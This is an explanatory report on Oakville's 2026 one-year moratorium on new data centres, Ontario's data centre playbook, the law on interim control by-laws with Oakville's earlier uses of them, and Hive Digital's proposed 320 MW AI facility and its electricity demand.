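# Oakville's one-year moratorium on new data centres and Ontario's data centre playbook

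## What a data centre needs and who decides on it in Ontario

On 11 August 2026, the council of Oakville, a town on Lake Ontario southwest of Toronto, passed Interim Control By-law 2026-129, a one-year moratorium on new data centres. The vote was unanimous and made Oakville the first Ontario municipality to impose such a moratorium, as CP24 reported in *Oakville enacts data centre pause as Ontario municipalities wrestle with AI buildout* (2026). Two days later, the Government of Ontario released its *Data Centre Playbook* (2026), a draft framework for deciding which data centres may connect to the province's electricity grid, and proposed charging them more for power. A data centre needs both a site where the town's rules allow it and electricity that the province lets it draw, so either government can hold up a project.

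### What a data centre is

A data centre is a building full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Online banking, streaming, websites and cloud storage all depend on data centres (Town of Oakville, 2026). Ontario already has dozens of them, according to The Narwhal (2026), a Canadian environmental news outlet.

An AI data centre is the same kind of building but uses much more electricity. Its chips train AI models and run them for users, drawing more electricity and giving off more heat in a given space than ordinary servers do. Developers now ask for hundreds of megawatts at a time, far more than older facilities used.

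Ontario's rules mostly do not depend on whether a building runs AI. Oakville's by-law covers data centres, "enterprise computing facilities" and similar high-intensity processing facilities of any kind, and the province sorts projects by their electrical size. The Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), which runs Ontario's power grid and electricity market, has its own categories, including two that do not depend on what the servers compute. A "colocation" centre's owner leases server space to several businesses, and a "hyperscale" centre has at least 5,000 server racks and 10,000 square feet of floor space.

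A data centre's first requirement is electricity. Servers draw power day and night, and a large site needs a substantial connection to the grid. It also needs backup generators in case the grid fails. Operators have to test those generators from time to time, so neighbours may notice the noise and exhaust even in a year without a blackout.

Almost all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, and the choice of cooling system determines how much water a site uses. In an evaporative system, water absorbs the heat and much of it escapes into the air as vapour. A 1 MW centre can use up to 25.5 million litres of cooling water a year, or about 70,000 litres a day, according to an estimate cited by The Narwhal. A Microsoft centre planned for Etobicoke, in Toronto's west end, has approval to use up to about 40 litres a second, or 1.2 billion litres a year. Both numbers are ceilings,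 and neither applies to a closed-loop system, which recirculates the same fluid and loses little of it. Some newer designs pipe liquid to a cold plate on the chip. Others release the heat through dry coolers, which use outdoor air. Dry cooling saves water but relies on fans, and the provincial government's draft playbook lists two noise sources, cooling fans and backup generators.

Finally, a data centre needs land and fibre-optic cables, which carry its data in and out. The site must have room for transformers, generators and cooling equipment as well as the servers. Its zoning must permit a data centre, and the site should preferably be some distance from homes.

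### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, and for a data centre it usually describes the most electricity the facility can draw at one moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, the amount used over time. A facility that draws a constant 1 MW uses 1 MWh in an hour and 8,760 MWh over the 8,760 hours in a year.

If the same facility runs at half load, it uses 4,380 MWh, but it still needs a 1 MW connection if it ever draws full power. Grid planners talk about megawatts because the wires and power plants must be able to handle the highest demand, however rarely it occurs.

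A data centre proposed in Burlington, Oakville's neighbour to the west, would draw 17 MW. Hive Digital Technologies, the developer whose land purchase in Oakville preceded the moratorium, has announced a 320 MW AI facility for the Greater Toronto Area, which would use about 2.8 million MWh a year at full capacity. Its 320 MW would equal roughly 1.3% of the province's recent peak demand, which the Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines put at about 25,000 MW in *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres* (2026). The ministry also estimated the demand of data centres already in the Industrial Conservation Initiative, a program that lets large users lower their bills by using less power in peak hours. Together they draw 100 to 200 MW, less than Hive's facility could draw alone.

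Data centres also add electricity demand faster than a town's population growth does, which is slow enough for utilities to plan around. A single site can add as much demand as a small city. The IESO classes data centres as "large step loads", meaning loads above 20 MW that arrive in big blocks over a short time. Construction typically takes months, and developers can add servers quickly once a building is up.

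### Oakville and Halton Region

Oakville had about 214,000 residents at the 2021 census. It lies between Mississauga and Burlington and is one of four municipalities in Halton Region, along with Burlington, Milton and Halton Hills. The region had 656,926 people in 2024, according to its report *Delivering Infrastructure to Support Housing* (2025).

The region is a second tier of local government with its own budget and services. Of each property tax dollar, 44 cents goes to the town, 38 cents to the region and 18 cents to education, according to the Town of Oakville's *Draft 2026 Budget at a Glance*.

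Oakville's official plan, the town's policy document on land use and growth, sets aside employment lands for workplaces such as factories, warehouses and offices. These lands are the natural place for a data centre, and the moratorium applies to them. The Town of Oakville's *Notice of passing of Interim Control By-law 2026-129* (2026) shows that the by-law applies to land in all seven wards. A data centre on employment land takes up space that another employer might want, which is one reason the town lists "employment land and long-term growth objectives" among the factors it would consider when reviewing a proposal.

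### Who decides what

No single body in Ontario approves a data centre as a whole. In July 2026, Oakville Mayor Rob Burton told staff to write a memo on data centres, including "utility capacity and jurisdictional responsibilities" (Town of Oakville, *Mayoral Direction 2026-001*, 2026).

The town controls land use. It writes the official plan and the zoning by-law, which sets binding rules on what an owner may build on each parcel, and issues building permits. Halton Region used to have a planning role too, but it reports that it has finished transferring its planning services to the four local municipalities (Halton Region, 2026). When a developer files an application, town staff review it, send it to outside agencies and utilities for technical comments, and make a recommendation to council. Anyone unhappy with the result may be able to appeal to the Ontario Land Tribunal, the provincial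 body that hears challenges to municipal planning decisions.

A council's power to refuse a data centre depends on what its zoning already permits. The Narwhal found that most Ontario municipalities have no zoning rules written specifically for data centres, so a project can often go ahead on general industrial land and council has little power to refuse it. In Burlington, for example, the official plan and zoning by-law already permit the 17 MW proposal on its industrial site, according to Mayor Marianne Meed Ward in *Proposed Data Centre in Burlington*. The city could require the applicant to submit 20 studies, on matters such as noise and cooling, but the use itself was not in question. An interim control by-law gives a council time to change the rules before that situation arises.

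Halton Region supplies Oakville's water and builds its wastewater system. *By-law No. 48-25*, which sets water rates for 2026, refers to the region's "exclusive responsibility" for producing, treating, storing and distributing water. These systems must also serve new housing. Halton is planning $5.2 billion of water, wastewater and road works to meet housing targets for 2031, and Oakville's target of 33,000 homes is the largest among the region's four municipalities.

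Halton's by-laws may set a firmer limit. Meed Ward writes that they forbid using municipal water as "cooling water", and that any data centre in the region must therefore be air-cooled. If that reading holds for every type of cooling system, the very large water figures from Toronto are a poor guide to Oakville, and the local argument should be more about electricity and fan noise.

The law firm BLG, in *Data centre regulation in Ontario* (2026), advises developers to ask first whether their facility will connect to the grid above or below 50 kilovolts. Below 50 kilovolts, the developer normally applies to the local distributor, which in Oakville is Oakville Hydro. Above that, the facility connects directly to the high-voltage transmission network, most of which Hydro One owns. Oakville Hydro and Hydro One are among the utilities working with the IESO on a plan for the area's future demand,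 according to a Burlington council motion that BurlingtonGreen (2026), a local environmental group, quoted in its comments to the city.

A facility above 10 MW that connects to the IESO's grid has to pass two studies. In the System Impact Assessment, the IESO determines whether the grid would stay reliable with the new load and what upgrades it would need. The transmission company studies the connection and its effects on other customers. The two studies can take more than 12 months, and the developer pays the fees. The parties then agree on who pays for new equipment. Some upgrades also need permission from the Ontario Energy Board, the regulator that writes the codes transmission and distribution companies follow.

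These are engineering and cost questions, and until recently nobody in the process had the job of asking whether Ontario wanted a particular data centre on its grid. A law that took effect in December 2025 changed this by letting the provincial cabinet set requirements that data centres must meet before they connect. The final playbook of 30 November 2026 contains criteria for the energy minister, Stephen Lecce, to use in choosing among projects. The criteria apply to projects above 50 MW whose application began on or after 3 June 2025, according to *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more for electricity* (Freeman, 2026). Lecce's authority to give conditional approvals depends on legislation that was still to come when the playbook appeared.

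Hive's 320 MW plan is far above the 50 MW threshold for the minister's criteria, but Burlington's 17 MW proposal is well below it, so the municipality and the utilities would decide on that one. The minister's approval does not change a town's zoning. The August draft asked developers to seek local support but did not formally require a council to vote in favour, although Ontario has such a rule for wind and solar farms.

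A developer could also try to avoid the grid by building its own power supply, which could be a gas plant on the site. The province encourages this, and The Narwhal reported in August that it would exempt a project from the playbook's process. Environmental permits and the town's land-use rules would then matter even more.

Ontario's environment ministry handles those permits. Anyone who takes more than 50,000 litres of water a day from a lake, river or well generally needs its permission. A data centre on municipal water draws from the region's supply instead, so the permit is unlikely to be the main check on one in Oakville. The ministry also regulates noise and air emissions, including generator exhaust. Provincial guidelines limit the sound from fixed industrial and commercial sources to between 40 and 60 decibels, or to the level of the background noise if that is louder, Now Toronto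 reported in *‘We can get left behind’*. A data centre does not have to go through a full environmental assessment, which would study the project's effects as a whole, according to an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault cited by The Narwhal. Each permit deals with its own subject, and the project as a whole is considered largely in the town's planning review and, for the biggest projects, by the minister.

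### Timeline, 2025 to December 2026

- 3 June 2025: Lecce introduces the energy bill that becomes Bill 40, the Protect Ontario by Securing Affordable Energy for Generations Act.
- 5 September to 4 November 2025: The energy ministry consults on new requirements for data centres that want a grid connection, in the Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines' *New Requirements for Data Centres Seeking to Connect to the Electricity Grid* (2025).
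- 11 December 2025: Bill 40 receives Royal Assent, the last step in becoming law, as Fabac (2026), Hamilton's chief planner, records in *ERO 026-0853*.
- May 2026: Hive announces its 320 MW facility, days after a subsidiary buys land in Oakville.
- 15 July 2026: Hamilton's council votes on a moratorium, the first in Ontario to do so, and narrowly rejects it.
- 17 July 2026: Oakville confirms that a developer may be considering land in the town for a data centre, and says that it has received no application.
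- 21 July 2026: Burton orders the staff memo.
- 29 July 2026: Mississauga's council tells staff to prepare an interim control by-law, according to the City of Mississauga's *Council recap* (2026).
- 11 August 2026: Oakville's council passes By-law 2026-129.
- 13 August 2026: The province publishes the draft playbook and takes comments until 12 September.
- 1 October 2026: The period for appealing Oakville's by-law ends without an appeal.
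- 30 November 2026: The province releases the final playbook with its AI Industrial Strategy, and announces legislation for a higher electricity rate for data centres above 1 MW.
- Early December 2026: Oakville's moratorium is in force. It runs until 11 August 2027 unless council extends it, which the Planning Act allows for up to one more year.

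## How an interim control by-law works, and Oakville's earlier uses of it

Before an Ontario council changes its zoning, section 34 of the Government of Ontario's *Planning Act* (1990) normally requires it to publish information about the change and hold a public meeting at least 20 days after giving notice. That can give a developer time to get a building permit under the old rules. Section 38 instead lets council stop the land use first, through an interim control by-law, and work out its permanent rules afterwards.

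### Section 38, step by step

Before council can restrict the use of land, it must pass a by-law or resolution directing "a review or study" of land use planning policies. Only a local municipality such as Oakville has this power, so Halton Region could not have used it. Council can approve the study and the restriction on the same evening. In February 2016, a single motion before Oakville's council ordered studies relating to the Glen Abbey golf course, set aside $300,000 for two of them, chose a lead consultant and attached the by-law, according to Oakville News' *Oakville Council to debate Interim Control By-law on Glen Abbey*.

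The subject of the study matters because section 38 covers only land use policy. Where a noisy building may stand is plainly a land use question, but whether Ontario has enough electricity is much harder to treat as one. In its notice of the 2026 by-law, the Town of Oakville described a review of official plan policies and zoning regulations covering noise, vibration, emissions and compatibility with nearby land.

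Council can then prohibit the use of land or buildings "for, or except for," the purposes it lists. It can therefore prohibit a single use, as Oakville did with power plants in 2009 and data centres in 2026, or every use except existing ones, as it did at Glen Abbey.

Council does not have to give notice or hold a hearing before voting on an interim control by-law. The city of London, Ontario, argued that this also let its council discuss such a by-law in closed meetings. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2007 that the meetings had to be public, and London's by-law was quashed.

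The first term can last up to a year. Council can extend it, again without a hearing, to a maximum of two years from the date of passing. The table applies the Act's time limits to Oakville's by-law.

| Step | Limit in section 38 | By-law 2026-129 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of passing | Within 20 days | Issued 21 August 2026 |
| Appeal | Within 50 days of passing | Deadline given as 1 October 2026 |
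| First term | One year | Ends 11 August 2027 |
| Longest term by extension | Two years from passing | 11 August 2028 |
| Another interim control by-law on the same land | Three years after the first one ends | August 2030 at the earliest |

If council has passed new zoning based on the study by the time the interim control by-law is due to expire, and nobody appeals, the new zoning applies. If somebody appeals, the interim control by-law stays in force until the Ontario Land Tribunal deals with the appeal, even past the two-year mark. If council has passed nothing, the old zoning returns unchanged, and a developer can use whatever rights it gave. Council then cannot freeze the land again for three years.

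That three-year bar applies to any land the first by-law covered, and the Ontario Court of Appeal ruled in 2022 that a council cannot avoid it by giving a different reason for a second by-law. Lenczner Slaght's *Hummel Properties Inc v Niagara-on-the-Lake (Town)* describes the ruling as the first appellate decision to confirm the point. The law firm acted for interveners in the case.

Oakville's data centre by-law covers employment land across the town, so council cannot pass another interim control by-law there, even for an unrelated problem, until 2030 or later. Until then, it could not do what Brantford did this year, when it passed an interim control by-law to pause development while it reviews its employment areas. Brantford acted partly because the province had changed the Planning Act's definition of an "area of employment", according to City of Brantford's *Interim Control By-law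 56-2026* (2026).

### What carries on during the freeze

A data centre already operating lawfully in the restricted area can keep running. Section 38 applies a rule from ordinary zoning that protects any use that was lawful on the day council passed the by-law, for as long as that use continues. The rule also protects an unbuilt building if the municipality issued its building permit before that day.

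Applying for a permit is not enough to bring a project under that rule. In Pelham, a town in Niagara, the company Landpark applied for building permits for a development that worried the town. The town passed an interim control by-law on agriculturally zoned land, and its chief building official refused the permits. The town later raised the minimum lot size from 1 acre to 1.5 acres, which defeated the developers' plans. They appealed the refusal, sued for damages and asked the courts to strike down the new lot size, according to the summary of the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Pedwell v. Pelham* (2003). A trial judge allowed their appeal, but the case went on to the Court of Appeal.

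A developer that has only bought land, as Hive's subsidiary had in Oakville, is even further from having a permit.

Section 38 restricts the use of land, but it does not suspend rezoning applications or the deadlines for deciding them. Under the current Act, an applicant can go to the Tribunal if council has not decided on a rezoning within 90 days, or within 120 days if the project also needs an official plan amendment and the owner applied for both on the same day. A developer can therefore move an application forward during the freeze, as happened in Oakville at Glen Abbey, when the deadlines were longer.

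### Who may appeal

Any person or public body that received notice of the by-law may appeal to the Tribunal. This applies to the first year and any extension. The appellant must state the objection and the reasons for it and pay a fee. According to the Town of Oakville's notice, an unincorporated residents' group cannot appeal in its own name, but a member can appeal on its behalf.

Oakville's notice correctly says that the by-law can be appealed. From April 2018 to June 2023, only the provincial minister could appeal an interim control by-law in its first year, and everyone else had to wait for an extension. The Helping Homebuyers, Protecting Tenants Act of 2023 removed that restriction, but many people still describe the old rule. The Municipality of West Elgin's *Interim control by-laws* still says that nobody can appeal a by-law when it is first passed, which has been wrong for more than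 three years.

The Act is stricter about who may appeal permanent zoning. Those who may appeal include the applicant, the minister and, if they made submissions before council voted, public bodies and the registered owners of affected land, but not ordinary neighbours. If Oakville follows its moratorium with new zoning for data centres, a company that owns affected land could challenge the rules as too strict, but residents who found them too weak would generally have no appeal.

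The by-law stays in force while the Tribunal considers an appeal against it, and the ruling may come late in the freeze's first year or after it. Landowners who appealed Oakville's March 2009 power plant by-law waited until December for a ruling. The Glen Abbey by-law took effect in February 2016, and the ruling came in May 2017, after the first year had ended. Even a developer with a good case may gain little from an appeal beyond a ruling that the by-law should have ended sooner.

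Nobody appealed the 2026 by-law, but a developer could still ask a court to quash it under section 273 of the Municipal Act. The developer would have to apply within one year of the by-law's passing.

### What tribunals and courts look for

The Tribunal decides whether the municipality had a proper reason to stop the development and study it, not whether the development is a good idea. In the Glen Abbey case, the Ontario Municipal Board, the Tribunal's predecessor, found that the by-law had a legitimate planning rationale, that council had passed it in good faith, and that it conformed with Halton Region's official plan and the province's growth plan, as Oakville News reported in *OMB upholds town's Interim Control By-law regarding Glen Abbey*. A municipality also has to do its study promptly and fairly, because the landowner bears the cost while the study continues.

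These tests are fairly easy for a prepared municipality to meet. A council needs a planning problem that its current rules do not address and a study that could lead to better rules. It does not have to prove that the use is harmful, because the study is meant to find that out.

Courts deal with legality, and most of the argument there is about whether council acted in good faith. In a leading example quoted in Caselaw Ninja's *Bad Faith*, North York, then a borough of Toronto, hurriedly rezoned one property to prevent its sale for use as a Zoroastrian temple, although the zoning already allowed a church. Local opposition was strong, and the borough gave the owner no notice and offered no planning reason. The court did not find that any councillor had gained personally, but it still found bad faith because council had acted arbitrarily and without the fairness and openness the law requires.

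*Equity Waste Management of Canada et al. v. Halton Hills (Town)*, a 1997 Ontario Court of Appeal decision, is the leading case on good faith in an interim control by-law, and it comes from Oakville's region. According to a summary of the decision, Halton Hills had approved a composting facility and a truck terminal in its Industrial Corridor. It then froze development in the whole corridor, and the companies behind the two projects went to court.

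In September 1994 Justice Greer sided with the companies and quashed the by-law, finding that many councillors "were simply concerned about their own re-election" that November and that the town had supplied its planning reasons afterwards. A later judgment reproduced in Western University's *Halton Hills and Equity Waste case* quotes these findings. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 1997, upholding the by-law. Political pressure is present in almost every such vote, and after *Equity Waste* a developer needs to show more than that to have a by-law quashed.

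A by-law can also fail because the council used the wrong tool. Lenczner Slaght's *Ontario Court of Appeal Restricts Municipality's Use of Interim Control By-Laws* (2022) describes a case from Niagara-on-the-Lake. After a 2018 election campaign that centred on development in the town's Old Town, the lord mayor-elect told staff to draft an interim control by-law. A developer, Hummel Properties, wanted to divide land that the by-law covered. The company lost before the first judge but won on appeal.

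The Court of Appeal found that the by-law did not relate to "land use" and that another interim control by-law already applied to Hummel's land, according to the Niagara Independent. Section 38 covers only what people do with land, while dividing a parcel changes who can own which part of it. The court left open whether the town had acted in bad faith and sent Hummel's claims of negligent misrepresentation and misfeasance in public office back for trial, as Niagara Now reported in *Development freeze was illegal, top court rules*. A municipality that misapplies section 38 can therefore lose its by-law and then face a claim for damages.

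Oakville's 2026 by-law looks fairly strong by these standards. It restricts a use of land, and the study is about planning rules. It also applies to a whole category of land in every ward, so it would be hard to present as aimed at one owner. The obvious argument against it is that council acted soon after Hive's purchase became known, but the by-laws Oakville successfully defended in 2009 and 2017 had similar timing.

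### The gas plant, 2009 to 2010

Oakville's first dispute was over a power plant. In 2008 the province ordered the Ontario Power Authority, an agency since merged into the IESO, to obtain a gas-fired plant for the southwest of the Toronto area. Of the four shortlisted companies, three proposed sites in Mississauga, and TransCanada Energy proposed one in Oakville on land owned by Ford.

In March 2009, council amended the official plan to prohibit new power plants above 10 MW until the town had studied their effects. It also passed an interim control by-law that stopped such plants for a year. Ford and TransCanada appealed both. Ford's lawyer told the Board that the purpose of the amendment was "a flat out prohibition" of power generation throughout Oakville, according to the Oakville Beaver (2009).

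That December, the Board struck down the open-ended amendment and upheld the time-limited by-law. The Auditor General of Ontario records the decision in *Coûts d'annulation de la centrale d'Oakville* (2013), the French edition of a special report on the cost of cancelling the Oakville power plant.

By then, TransCanada had already signed a 20-year contract, in October 2009, for a 900 MW plant to open by 8 February 2014, and had ordered two sets of turbines. The Board's member said the schedule might prove too ambitious, according to a newspaper report in the Ontario Community Newspapers archive.

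The town then used the by-law to reject TransCanada's site plan in December 2009. In March 2010 a town committee cited it in refusing to let Ford split off the parcel that TransCanada needed. Ford's lawyer argued that the by-law was irrelevant because Ford was asking only to divide land, not to build a plant. The chair replied, "How can we ignore the municipal council's decision", as the Oakville Beaver reported in *Committee cites interim control bylaw in decision* (2010). The lawyer's argument looks stronger today because the court in the Hummel case held that an interim control by-law cannot prohibit the division of land, although a committee may have other grounds for refusing a division.

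Council extended the by-law to the full two years, ending 31 March 2011. It also prepared for the end of the freeze. In February 2010 it passed an air quality by-law that required any facility emitting more than 300 kilograms of fine particles a year to get the town's approval, even if it already had the province's, according to Mondaq's *New Health Protection Air Quality By-law in the Town of Oakville*. Council passed three more by-laws on power plants in September. By October TransCanada had five appeals before the Board and four cases in court.

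On 7 October 2010 the province cancelled the plant, and it later agreed with TransCanada on a replacement in Napanee, a town in eastern Ontario. The Auditor General of Ontario (2013) estimated the net cost at $675 million over 20 years, and possibly $140 million more if gas delivery charges rose. Electricity customers would pay $635 million of the $675 million, and taxpayers would pay the rest. The Ontario Power Authority had estimated the total at $310 million, using different assumptions about opening dates and the present value of future payments.

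Most of the $675 million came from the province's later decisions rather than from Oakville's resistance itself. At a hearing recorded in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Standing Committee on Justice Policy* (2013), Auditor General Bonnie Lysyk agreed that $513 million was extra cost from choosing Napanee, which is far from both the gas supply and the customers who needed the power. The premier's office had also assured TransCanada that it would receive the full financial value of its contract.

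The province might have avoided paying. Under the contract, either side could end it without penalty if events outside their control delayed the plant by more than 24 months, and TransCanada had already given notice twice that the town's actions might cause a delay. Lysyk wrote that "it may well have been possible" for the power authority to wait, at no cost (Global News, 2013).

The interim control by-law could not have done this alone, because it could run for less than 18 months after the contract was signed and the exit clause required more than 24 months of delay. Lysyk's argument depends on the town's other by-laws and the court cases continuing to delay the project. Mayor Rob Burton, who was also mayor in 2026, testified that he would have fought to the Supreme Court.

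Oakville succeeded partly because the province chose not to overrule the town, although it had just overruled King Township, north of Toronto. King passed an interim control by-law against a 393 MW gas plant in January 2010 and began changing its official plan to prohibit the plant. That July, the province exempted the plant's site from the changes by regulation, citing an urgent local need for power. It considered Oakville's case less urgent, and the Auditor General found that the premier's office did not want to intervene there.

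### Glen Abbey, 2016 to 2018

ClubLink, the owner of the Glen Abbey golf course, wanted to replace it with 3,200 homes and 121,000 square feet of offices and shops, according to the Town of Oakville's *Glen Abbey information*. On 1 February 2016 council voted unanimously to restrict the property to its existing uses for a year. Council also ordered three studies, on the town's urban structure, the economic effects of redevelopment and the course's value as a heritage landscape.

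ClubLink's lawyer called the by-law unnecessary. Town staff had a narrower worry than the 3,200 homes. The existing zoning already allowed some development on the property, and staff feared that ClubLink could damage heritage features during the study, according to a report archived by Ontario Community Newspapers. Protecting what a municipality is trying to study is probably the best use of section 38.

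The studies took longer than a year, and on 1 November 2016 council extended the by-law to 31 January 2018. ClubLink still filed its redevelopment application nine days later. Oakville News had predicted in its report on the original vote, *Interim Control By-law to restrict Glen Abbey redevelopment Passed Unanimously*, that the by-law would keep the town from having to accept any further proposals.

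That prediction was wrong. In May 2017 the Board upheld the by-law and its extension. On 7 June it ruled separately that ClubLink's application was complete, which meant council had to decide on it within set time limits. Council had until 5 October to decide on the rezoning and until 4 December for the official plan amendment, and ClubLink could go to the Board if it missed either date, according to INsauga's *What's Happening With the Battle Over Glen Abbey in Oakville?*. Both deadlines fell before the end of the freeze, so the town lost much of the extra time the by-law had given it.

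It still finished before the by-law expired. Council designated the golf course as a heritage property on 20 December 2017, then approved official plan and zoning amendments and a conservation plan for the site, according to Oakville News' *Oakville Council approves additional Glen Abbey Golf Course protections*. After January 2018, ClubLink had to defeat those permanent measures.

ClubLink challenged the town's heritage by-laws in court and won at first. In 2019 the Ontario Court of Appeal largely reversed that decision, holding that the town had the authority to pass the by-laws and had not acted in bad faith. ClubLink gave up the redevelopment in 2021, more than three years after the interim control by-law expired.

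## Hive's 320-megawatt plan and the town's first response, May to August 2026

On 18 May 2026, Hive Digital Technologies told investors that it would build a 320 MW data centre in the Greater Toronto Area. The company described a 25-acre site between Toronto and Waterloo but did not name Oakville. Two months later, the town confirmed that a developer might be considering land in Oakville.

### The company and its site

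Hive's subsidiary Buzz High Performance Computing paid C$46 million for about 21 acres and C$12 million for an adjoining 4 acres, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Announces 320 MW Sovereign AI Infrastructure in Greater Toronto* (2026). Buzz planned to open a facility there in the second half of 2027 for more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. It planned to spend about C$3.5 billion on the project, of which the land makes up less than 2%.

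The Canadian Press found from land records that a Hive subsidiary had bought property in Oakville days before the announcement, CP24 reported. Buzz may have started buying earlier. Baxtel's trade database entry, *BUZZ HPC*, gives the site an Oakville postal code and dates the two purchases to January and May 2026, but cites no documents. Both accounts can be right if the land records concerned the May purchase.

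Hive earns most of its revenue by mining bitcoin. *Hive plans 320-megawatt AI data centre near Toronto* (Reevely, 2026) calls it a "Vancouver-founded bitcoin miner turned data-centre operator". Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's public record, and the winners receive new bitcoin. In the year to 31 March 2026, mining brought in US$278.3 million of Hive's US$297.8 million in revenue (HIVE Digital Technologies, 2026). Its AI and other high-performance computing business brought in the remaining US$19.5 million, or about 7%. The company lost US$148.4 million that year, mainly because of depreciation and other non-cash items.

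The results also suggest why Hive wants to move into AI. In the last quarter of that year, its mining revenue fell 24% from the previous quarter, as the average price of bitcoin dropped by about 27%. Long contracts to house other companies' computers would bring in steadier income. Hive estimates that the Toronto-area site could earn about US$360 million a year, more than the whole company's revenue in its last financial year. The estimate assumes 200 MW of computing equipment, a price of US$150 per kilowatt per month and 15-year terms. Hive based the price on comparable companies' contracts and did not name a tenant for the site.

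Hive has experience with large electrical projects. In 2025 it opened 300 MW of data centre capacity in Paraguay in three phases between June and November, and built two large substations there. But it built that capacity for Bitcoin mining and to Tier I, the industry's most basic reliability standard. The new site would be Tier III, which requires more spare equipment so that staff can service any part of the power and cooling systems without shutting down the computers.

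The Oakville site would have about 44 times the capacity of Buzz's earlier AI project in Toronto. For that project, Hive bought a 7.2 MW data centre for $17.25 million in cash and shares, according to Connect CRE's *Hive Digital Buys Toronto Data Centre to Fuel Buzz Expansion*. Buzz planned to fit it with liquid cooling and rent space to businesses and governments (Bowden, 2025, *BUZZ HPC to Build New AI Supercomputing Center in Toronto*). Buzz had 5,500 GPUs running when it announced the Oakville site, which would hold 100,000.

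Hive would also need to raise most of the C$3.5 billion, which is several times its annual revenue. Its largest recent financing, in April 2026, was a US$115 million sale of notes that investors can exchange for shares. The company warns investors about "uncertainty of additional financing" and the need for government consents.

### Whether Hive has the power

In its May announcement, Hive described the site as "benefiting from a 320 MW power allocation", which sounds as if the company already has the electricity, but then said only that Buzz had "secured major milestones" towards the 320 MW. Hive did not mention a finished IESO study or a signed connection agreement, either of which would be much better evidence.

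Hive seems to have chosen the site for its access to the grid. Chief executive Aydin Kilic said the company had been "strategically land-banking by regional substations", meaning that it buys land near where it can get a large connection. Baxtel lists Hydro One as the utility and expects the campus to connect to the transmission network through its own transformer station. The project would then depend less on Oakville Hydro's local wires than on the high-voltage lines and stations that serve the whole area.

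The 2027 opening date was ambitious even before council froze new data centres in August. Hive had not yet applied to the town, and the two grid studies alone can take more than a year. Baxtel lists 2028 for the first phase and 2031 for the last expansion, which seems more realistic.

### How much electricity 320 MW is

The facility would use at most 2.8 million MWh a year, running at full load, and would probably use less, based on Hive's own figures.

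The company expects 200 MW of "IT load", the power used by the computers. The rest would run cooling, lighting and other equipment. A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Hive says its design will keep PUE below 1.3, so 200 MW of computing should need no more than about 260 MW in total on average.

Hive has not explained the other 60 MW. Some of it may be for hot days, when cooling systems work harder than average, and some may be a reserve or room for more computers. A data centre also rarely runs every machine at full capacity. The table shows three possible levels of use and compares them with a home assumed to use 750 kilowatt-hours a month, or 9 MWh a year.

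| Average draw | Energy in a year | Equivalent number of homes |
|---|---|---|
| 320 MW, the full connection | 2.80 million MWh | 311,000 |
| 260 MW, full computing load at a PUE of 1.3 | 2.28 million MWh | 253,000 |
| 195 MW, three-quarters of that load | 1.71 million MWh | 190,000 |

Even the lowest figure is far more than Oakville's homes would use. At three people to a home, the town's 214,000 residents would fill about 71,000 homes. Hive's data centre would use as much electricity as hundreds of thousands of households. Data centres often use as much as "tens of thousands of households per facility", according to a York University report from April 2026 quoted in INsauga's *Concerns raised about proposed data centre in Mississauga*.

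The facility could also draw about as much power as the rest of the town. Ontario has roughly 16 million people and a peak demand of about 25,000 MW, or about 1.6 kilowatts per person, including offices and factories. At that rate, Oakville's share of the peak would be about 330 MW. This estimate is rough because the town's mix of homes and industry differs from the province's.

The facility's share of Ontario's annual electricity use would be higher than its 1.3% share of peak demand, because the province's demand falls at night and in mild weather while a data centre's stays fairly steady. The provincial system could absorb a load of this size more easily than the local grid, where one customer would roughly double a town's demand.

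### From the July statement to the staff memo

Oakville first commented publicly on the matter on 17 July, in response to inquiries. The Town of Oakville (2026) said it was aware that a developer might be considering land for a data centre, but that nobody had applied. Without an application, there was no formal planning process or public meeting. The town encouraged developers to hold an information meeting before applying, though provincial law does not require one.

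Four days later, Mayor Rob Burton issued Mayoral Direction 2026-001. He used section 284.3 of the Municipal Act, part of Ontario's "strong mayor" powers, which lets a mayor order research from municipal staff without a council vote. The Town of Oakville published the direction, which gave staff until 10 August to write a memo on five subjects:

1. Infrastructure: electricity, water, wastewater and telecommunications, including how much capacity the utilities have and who is responsible for each service.
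2. Environment: emissions, effects on local environmental systems, and ways to conserve resources and reduce harm.
3. Law: the planning rules that apply, and whether a data centre is compatible with what surrounds it.
4. Economic development: what data centres would do for employment.
5. Municipal practice: what other municipalities are doing.

Burton's direction asked staff about "implications and opportunities", so it covered the possible benefits of data centres as well as the problems. He took a similar position on 16 August at Ontario's Big City Mayors, a group of mayors from the province's larger municipalities, when he seconded a motion by Burlington's mayor, Marianne Meed Ward. The *Motion on Coordinated Federal, Provincial, Regional and Municipal Response to Data Centre* (2026) acknowledges that data centres support manufacturing, life sciences and finance, and warns that they need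 large amounts of electricity as well as other city and regional services.

Staff finished the memo in just over two weeks. The town posted it on 6 August with the papers for the 10 August council meeting, where council received it. In its public summary, the town describes the memo as an overview of "opportunities and considerations" and lists the same broad subjects as the mayor's direction. The summary contains no estimate of spare electrical capacity, water demand, noise levels, jobs or tax revenue.

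A more precise answer would have been difficult in August because staff had no application, and so no site plan or equipment list to assess. Noise depends on the number and type of fans, their location and their distance from the nearest homes. Water use depends on the cooling system. The Town of Oakville's news release, *Oakville Council approves Interim Control By-law to support further study* (2026), refers only to "preliminary industry discussions" that suggested some interest in Oakville.

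The day after receiving the memo, council froze new data centres and ordered a longer review that also covers electricity, water, noise and the environment.

### Electricity and water

On electricity, the town has to rely mostly on other organisations. The regional plan from the IESO and local utilities, which BurlingtonGreen raised in its comments to Burlington, was due to produce recommendations in 2026. Those recommendations should be more useful to Oakville than a provincial total, because a province can have enough power plants and still lack capacity on the lines into one town.

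*Sharing the load* (2026), a report by the Toronto innovation centre MaRS Discovery District and the climate consultancy Mantle Climate, argues that AI infrastructure could strengthen Ontario's energy systems. For example, operators could postpone some computing when the grid is under strain. Training an AI model is easier to delay by a few hours than answering a user's question. Hive expects its site to handle "low-latency inference", meaning quick answers to users, along with other work, so only part of the site's load is likely to be flexible.

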